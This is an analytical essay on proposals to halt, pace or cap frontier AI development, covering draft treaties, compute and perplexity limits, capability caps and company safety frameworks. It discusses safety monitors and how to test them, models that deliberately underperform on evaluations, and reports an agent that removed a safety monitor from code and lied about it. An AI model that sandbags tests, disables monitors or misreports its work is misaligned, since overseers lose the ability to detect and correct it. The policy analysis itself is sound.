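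Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about using airstrikes to enforce a halt. One thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, was more than 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the chance below 20%. Others replied that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another reader noted that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. The risk from AI therefore has to justify the means of enforcing a halt as well as the halt itself, and someone who puts that risk at 10% could reasonably accept a treaty but reject airstrikes on a nuclear power.

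### Calls that rest mainly on alignment

ControlAI, a campaign group, based its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* on the claim that nobody has a method for controlling something more intelligent than people. In the plan's first phase, countries would pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would follow, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer could not undo these measures. ControlAI's founder was still calling for a ban in June 2026, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

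Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would cause human extinction. If they are right, weighing the benefits has little point, because nobody would survive to enjoy them. Their claim is about present methods, so it doesn't rule out that better ones might work.

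Two months later, four of their colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They rely on a much weaker premise than the book does, claiming only that success at alignment is far from guaranteed and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

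As evidence that developers are not on track, Scher and colleagues cite jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. They also cite models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Jailbreaks seem weak evidence of a future takeover, since a jailbroken model is doing what somebody asked. Models that lie despite their developers' best efforts are closer to the failure that Scher and colleagues fear.

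Their draft treaty limits AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would have forbidden DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

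To check compliance, governments would track new AI chips and locate existing ones. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to small companies and university laboratories as well as the leading developers.

Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after five years a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one 32 times larger does now. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because people can share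 an idea for a better algorithm by email, whereas frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips.

The halt would last as long as alignment takes to solve, "potentially decades". In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher contrasted this with plans for American companies to race ahead of China. Some of those plans would leave only a couple of months for safety work. He and his colleagues admit their treaty would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also admit the political will for it does not exist.

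In Scher and colleagues' view, only the risk that misaligned AI permanently disempowers people makes a halt the one acceptable policy. They also list mass unemployment, war, biological attacks and extreme concentrations of power, but think humanity could probably survive all of these. They say people who are not worried about misalignment might still support a halt because of these other risks.

### Calls with more than one condition

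The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. One of its criteria for such a system is a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. An international agency would approve larger training runs only if their safety could be guaranteed. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI says, "we should never allow training of such systems." No other call for a halt states the conclusion against building so plainly. But hardly any technology could meet PauseAI's demand for a guarantee if it is taken literally.

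PauseAI wants both solved alignment and democratic control, because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control. It also suggests banning training on copyrighted material, partly to slow the growth of inequality. The next version, PauseAI (2025), described the pause as "temporary" and replaced GPT-4 in the headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

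The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, has 134,015 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unsolved alignment would be enough to keep the prohibition in place. Even if alignment were solved, the prohibition would remain if the public opposed superintelligence for another reason, such as not wanting to lose their jobs to it.

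| Call | What would stop | For how long | Role of unsolved alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | One worry among several |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | The whole case |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Until they are safe and under democratic control | Sufficient for a permanent ban, but not the only concern |
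| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Development of superintelligence | 20 years | The main reason |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | The whole case |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until science and the public approve | One of two conditions |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations and some research | Potentially decades | The main reason |

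### From halting to pacing

In July 2026, people inside the AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that the signatories wanted governments and companies to develop the means to slow AI later if they had to, but did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet.

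The signatories were mostly worried about AI taking over AI research. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed, said the slowdown he had in mind would be temporary, and that progress would still be much faster than it was then.

This argument claims less than the case for a halt. People who want a halt now have to believe that the risk is already too high and that stopping is better than carrying on carefully, while people who want the means to slow down need to believe only that those means might be necessary one day and would take time to develop. If being unable to slow down in an emergency would do 1,000 times as much harm as developing the means, they would be worth having even if the chance of an emergency were only slightly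 above 0.1%. Nearly everyone who supports a halt should therefore support the letter, as can many people who don't want a halt.

People with very different views of the risk signed the letter. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. Ball thinks that with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well. The drawback of a letter they could all sign is that it commits nobody to slow down at any particular point. Even if the signatories got the ability to slow down that they asked for, they could still disagree about when to use it.

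In July, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown in which superintelligence would arrive over "maybe a decade or so" instead of in a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's options for slowing development include requiring safety cases and reserving a minimum share of computing power for alignment and safety work.

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the July letter and said that companies had to slow down now. He proposed that they give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

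Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO would slow American companies only as far as their lead over Chinese ones allows, and would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but an Associated Press report, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, cites him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Unless export controls widen the gap or China slows down too, his plan cannot provide all the time he wants.

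In November he suggested a legal speed limit. Diario TI reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. That would allow roughly four to six such steps a year. The wait would matter a lot if AI could otherwise produce a new generation every few days, but it would hardly affect a company that releases a major model every six months.

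Some people still thought that developers should stop. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that nobody at a frontier lab should be doing research to make models more capable. The usual reply is that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Irving thinks the danger is now so great that a lab does better to stop even if it stops alone, and that stopping makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

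Senator Bernie Sanders also asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, reminding them that their companies had promised to stop in some circumstances. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, which was a failure of control, and the first use of AI to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to biological weapons. Like the signatories of the 2023 letter, he asked for one halt to address both misalignment and misuse.

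### Whether a halt would stop alignment research

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would hamper alignment research because researchers need capable models to work on. Amodei holds a similar view of that period, comparing alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

But he thinks the situation has changed, and describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Thomas's list of uses for extra time includes better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, independent audits and detailed investigations of particular incidents. Researchers could do much of this with existing models, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow it. Belrose's objection was therefore stronger in 2023, and weakens the more capable models are when a halt begins.

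Scher and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, expect the most difficult alignment problems to appear only in systems too dangerous to learn from. Researchers who halt now might therefore learn all they can from current models without encountering those problems. Supporters of a halt have to hope, without much evidence, that theory can make up for that missing experience, and Yudkowsky allows decades for this. Supporters of pacing have to hope, also without much evidence, that each new model is enough like the last for developers to notice trouble in time.

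The treaty's research restrictions might also cover some alignment work. A method that makes training more reliable could also make it more efficient, and officials would have to decide whether to allow it.

### Whether a halt would ever end

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, objected in 2023 that a pause could become indefinite. Yudkowsky and PauseAI partly intend this, since they would rather never build superintelligence than build it without knowing how to align it. The objection is more troubling for people who want only a temporary pause, or who fear that a halt would continue after researchers had solved alignment.

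Earlier halts suggest that a pause could end quickly or last for decades. Most recombinant DNA research resumed within a year or so, but California's ban on new nuclear plants has lasted fifty years. In *Pause World*, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore imagines a world in which people ask how much AI they should build, not how much they can. She thinks even a treaty between the United States and China would be a strong base for expanding the pause. Her approach would give the public more say over AI, but it will not reassure someone who shares Barnett's worry.

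A long halt would also become more intrusive. PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent system for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on home computers. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving computer hardware. A halt lasting decades would probably need such limits, though a six-month pause would not. Enforcing the longer halt would also require surveillance of many more people than those at the few frontier companies.

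### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, and only one of them, the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, depends on those states ignoring a halt.

Scher and colleagues largely agree with Amodei about a halt that leaves some countries out. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be global, and that the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and that competition with China would be manageable if it were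 the only worry.

Whether a global halt is feasible depends largely on whether governments can track AI chips. Amodei's plan depends on this too, because he wants the United States to stop chip smuggling into China. If governments can track chips, they have some of what they would need to verify a halt. Verifying a halt would be harder than enforcing export controls, because inspectors would also have to check how each country was using its chips, and someone would have to watch for forbidden research. But it is hard to be confident that export controls can work and also certain that a halt can't be verified.

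AI companies would probably need a law or treaty to hold them to a halt. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) notes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Neither the American president nor the Chinese press welcomed even a slowdown. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal. According to Business Today, he accepted that there could be some guardrails but said the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". ynet reports that he also blamed "very negative forces" for describing scenarios that would not happen. Because he rejected the claim about danger as well as the proposed remedy, a treaty that solved the problem of competition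 might not persuade him.

His adviser David Sacks said that if the companies really wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking permission. He thought their request for rules allowing them to coordinate could look like extortion of the public. Sam Altman partly agreed, saying that companies should not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, but he insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

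The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper close to the government, called Amodei's plan a Cold War method. It said his real aim was to hold back Chinese technology, preserve American supremacy and keep Beijing from helping to write global AI rules. The newspaper's view is not necessarily the government's, but the complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it advanced chips.

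MIRI's draft treaty is less open to this complaint. China and the United States would share leadership of the executive council and face the same limits on training, and the American lead would disappear. Those terms might make a halt easier for Beijing to accept than pacing, but for the same reason it would be very hard to persuade a president who wants to win. The two governments have at least begun to talk, and by November the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

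## Capping capability at the level that can be assured

A capability cap stops AI development only where developers can no longer show that the risk is tolerable, whereas a halt stops it however safe or dangerous the next system would be. Applying the cap means measuring how capable a system is, estimating how much risk the available safeguards would leave at that level, and permitting the system only if that risk is below an agreed limit. The cap rises when better safeguards, or better evidence about them, bring the estimated risk at the next level below the limit.

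A capability cap applies the rule in the argument against building to each level of capability separately. Someone who thinks no superintelligence could meet the standard can still let developers build weaker systems that meet it.

### A cap for four invented levels

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year from any one system. The main safeguard is a monitor meant to catch the system if it attempts something catastrophic. The remaining risk is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the share of attempts the monitor would miss. The figures in the table are invented.

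| Level | Chance of an attempt in a year | Share missed now | Remaining risk now | Share missed by a better monitor | Remaining risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

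The cap is at level 2 now, and the better monitor raises it to level 3. Even with that monitor, level 4 would carry 100 times the acceptable risk. Moving from level 3 to level 4 multiplies the remaining risk by 200, because an attempt becomes 5 times as likely and the monitor misses 40 times as large a share of attempts.

Evaluators could test the monitor by planting attempts for it to catch. By the rule of three, if it caught all of about 1,200 planted attempts, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 400. That number is manageable, but the planted attempts would have to be as hard to spot as the system's own.

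Nobody knows how to measure the chance of an attempt, so a cautious regulator might assume that the system will certainly make one. The monitor alone would then have to meet the limit by missing no more than 1 attempt in 10,000. No level in the table would pass, even with the better monitor.

The cap also depends on the risk limit. If the limit were 1.25 in a billion a year, as in the earlier worked example, even level 1 with the better monitor would be 800 times too risky, and the cap would amount to a ban. People who disagree about how strict the limit should be will therefore disagree just as much about where to put the cap.

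### Training compute

Regulators could measure capability by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. They can know this number before training starts and check it by counting chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher cap of 10²⁷ in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would also limit running a model to 10²⁰ operations a second.

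Better algorithms would weaken Aguirre's cap as well as the treaty's. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves each year, then in ten years a run at the treaty's limit will achieve what a run at Aguirre's limit, which is 1,000 times larger, achieves today. If the number falls by two-thirds each year, this will take a little over six years. Officials would have to keep lowering the limits to stop capability from rising. Scher and colleagues expect this problem to begin before their treaty takes effect, and they would let governments change its limits.

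Compute is also a poor guide to how much risk a developer can rule out. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ greatly in what they can do and in how easily people can monitor them. A regulator who used compute to enforce a cap based on assurance would need to keep revising how much compute the cap allows.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A regulator could instead test whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as breaking into a well-defended network. This is closer to what the regulator wants to know, but a test only shows what the model did with the prompts, tools and time that the evaluators gave it. If the model can do more than that, the evaluators have under-elicited its capability.

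Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Evaluators who try ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Evaluators can make more attempts, but they cannot try every tool or method that somebody might later invent.

Some under-elicitation could be deliberate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that a company might train its models to do badly on tests to avoid stricter limits. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, and by having other AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

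*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 paper by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, gives this optimism some support. They trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password. But someone has to supply the examples, which is harder if the model can do something no human expert can. A failed test therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a cap based on such tests needs a margin for what the evaluators missed.

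### Perplexity

OpenAI prefers a measure called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model processes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Evaluators take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a large sample. This average is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. A lower score is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

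In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki argues that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mostly consists of building a better predictor, and that later techniques harness the intelligence this produces. He also published OpenAI's own scores. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that these scores come from a fixed sample of the company's code that the models had not seen in training. The percentages in the table show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

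| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

These differences are small for such large changes in what the models could do, so an error of a few hundredths could put a model on the wrong side of a cap. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

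Mint's *Explained* reproduces four weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed. One is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Another is that laboratories train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently, so a model that scores 0.8 on tokens averaging four characters predicts as well, per character, as one that scores 1.0 on tokens averaging five. Laboratories could correct for this by reporting scores per character, but they would still have to agree on a test that suited everyone's training data. Mowshowitz thinks the scores would be useful even before they agreed on one, because outsiders could follow each company's progress from one model to the next.

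Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not measure gains from reasoning. Letting a model work through a problem before answering makes it much more capable but does not improve its score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although OpenAI had greatly improved its models in the almost three years between the two releases. If the industry had adopted a perplexity cap at GPT-4's level in 2023, the cap would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

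The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, which is above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. If that floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 13% of the avoidable error, while the same improvement from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so regulators would have to set thresholds closer together as models approached it.

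Perplexity still has an advantage over compute, because a better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if the developer uses no more compute. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on. But a company could comply with a perplexity cap and put all its effort into improving reasoning, so a regulator would also need capability tests.

### What OpenAI proposed

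Pachocki's essay proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. The milestone for crossing a limit would be concrete, such as "the development of a successor to CoT monitors" (tools that check a model's chain of thought), an example quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

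He sees the matter as urgent because AI might discover a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models get better at noticing when people are testing them.

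OpenAI's chief scientist did not say where the first limit should be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is a forecast of where new capabilities may appear, not the cap he wants. Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

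On 30 November OpenAI turned the idea into two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second is that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

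For the first threshold, OpenAI would judge those safeguards mainly by monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. That is a sensible start, since people can't correct behaviour they can't detect. But OpenAI gives no number for the threshold and no score that would count as monitorable, and it names nobody to enforce either. It admits that applying the standards will take some judgement, which makes it more important who applies them.

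Monitorability is only part of safety. A monitor may clearly show that agents are breaking into a network, but too late for anyone to stop them. A fuller test would measure both how often people noticed the attempt and how often they prevented the damage.

### What Amodei proposed

In his November essay, Amodei listed five elements for American legislation on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them as risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, adds that officials could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, but would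 have to follow a defined procedure.

A power to block internal training is closer to a cap than ordinary product regulation is, but it still requires a measure of capability. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a specific test. He also worries that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without revealing much.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a new model would wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. People would use the time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction to keep it under control.

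Without an extension, the waiting period slows the growth of capability but doesn't cap it. Even if a model did badly in every safety test, its developer could start building the successor on day 91 unless the government had blocked it. The waiting period would work as a cap if the agency could keep extending it until the developer had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic is trying out a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The objection is reasonable because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably might also make it a better programmer. Embedded evaluators could check how Anthropic classifies its research, if they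 can see enough of it.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the large laboratories to write the rules in their own favour. A cap would partly address his concern because it would restrict those laboratories before smaller developers, but officials with wide discretion could still favour one large company over another.

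Amodei's proposal may get a hearing in Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be less receptive. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, a cap that would stay fixed however good the safeguards became.

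### AI Futures' plan for the United States

*How to pace the US frontier* gives more specific numbers. The AI Futures Project published it in the summer of 2026 as a set of tentative options for the US government, starting with the easiest to carry out.

The government could begin with a temporary pause by requiring AI companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It could later relax the rule, for example by requiring at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave up to 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that used the safety research share to improve its models would therefore pay the full cost of work its rivals could use, so it would have little reason to cheat.

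Instead of fixed shares, companies could wait until about nine months after a model finished training before using it in their AI research. If each model helped to build the next, this would allow little more than one step a year, compared with four to six under Amodei's wait and up to 26 under Anthropic's. The delay would also give people outside the companies time to use a model before it helped to develop its successors.

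The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk if a government could run one well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. A company could then go faster by making its systems safer, for instance by using a less efficient design that people could monitor more easily. If each company were instead given a fixed share of computing power, it would gain nothing from making its systems safer.

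The 1% comes from an example in which AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 42%. After about two months, it would pass the 6% that Altman called unacceptable.

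The AI Futures Project calls this limit enormously high and contrasts it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. It derives the limit from what it thinks the United States could achieve alone, not from what people would tolerate. This is the concession Amber asked Coral to make in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The limit may be the best available policy if China will not cooperate, but meeting it would not show that a company's system was acceptably safe. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement, which could gain years or even decades. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted alone.

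The plan also depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Rules about shares of computing power are cruder but harder to abuse, because auditors can check them and they apply to every company equally. But most of the extra time they provide comes early, when systems are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI could help more with safety research.

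### Whether a cap would hold

Developers can stay below a cap only if they know what a model will be able to do before they finish building it. Perplexity helps because they can watch it fall during training and stop when it reaches the limit. But Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. OpenAI does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it. A cautious first limit would therefore stop models before they reached 0.70, and later limits would let them go further in small steps.

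A model can also become more capable after it has passed its tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting, new tools and extra training. Most improved performance as much as increasing the original training compute at least fivefold would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. If regulators thought that models trained with up to 10²⁶ operations were safe, they would need to set the cap at 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for a fivefold improvement. If a developer had published the model for download, nobody could recall it when someone found a larger improvement.

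Many copies of a permitted model working together might also be able to do things that no single copy could. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a test of one agent would not have shown what hundreds could do by sharing information and dividing up the work. A cap therefore needs to cover the number of copies, their tools and their ability to communicate. Aguirre's limit on the rate of computation is one way to do this, although better software would make that limit less effective too.

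The most serious difficulty is that developers may not be able to assure even the systems they already have. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent running on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. OpenAI found out, so its oversight did not fail completely, but the incident casts doubt on how well current models can be monitored. If monitoring gets worse as capability grows, an honest assessment might put the cap below models that are already in use. OpenAI's second principle covers progress beyond a threshold, but not whether a company should withdraw a model that turns out to be past it. A cap that applied only to new models would leave the risk from existing ones in place.

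### Limiting autonomy instead

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit in their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" could be very intelligent but would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Scientists could ask it about diseases or materials and run the experiments themselves.

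Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. In the invented table, this would reduce the share of dangerous attempts that get through, whereas using Scientist AI alone should reduce the chance of an attempt.

Aguirre makes a related distinction between autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high levels of all three, and would put lighter rules on those that lack at least one. A highly intelligent system that only predicts protein shapes would lack both autonomy and generality, so a regulator might allow it even if training it took a great deal of compute.

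Limits on autonomy would preserve many of the medical and scientific benefits that make people reluctant to halt AI. But the limits would be hard to enforce, because a short program can turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. The program prompts the system for the action that would best achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. Companies would have a strong incentive to write such programs, since customers pay for agents that finish a job without supervision. Criminals could also act on dangerous answers themselves, so a non-agentic system would still need safeguards against misuse.

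Developers would also have to show that the system had no goals, which is a claim about alignment. A model trained to predict what people write might learn to imitate people who pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training their system to explain why people write what they do instead of imitating them. Nobody has shown that the method works in a system as capable as the agents it would replace, so a regulator would need evidence for this design too before exempting it from a cap.

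## Whether developers stop or revise their own safeguards

A capability cap works only if a company that reaches it stops. The nearest equivalents for now are the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, and critics expect companies to rewrite them whenever they cannot meet them. The records of Anthropic and OpenAI partly support this. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, partly because it doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. But both companies stopped important work later that year.

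New evidence can justify relaxing a safety rule, as when biologists relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA after experiments suggested that the danger was small. One way to judge a revision is to ask whether the company's reason for it would still hold if the company had no rivals and could build every safeguard it wanted. Evidence that a danger is smaller than people feared would still hold, but the arguments that a rival will build the system anyway or that a safeguard is too hard for one company would not.

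### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic planned a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

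The promise had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it, as Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

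Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund found that the company had removed this language. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a roadmap of safety targets and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. It describes the targets as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than "hard commitments". Many of the stronger safeguards it once promised for future models are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic will adopt them if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

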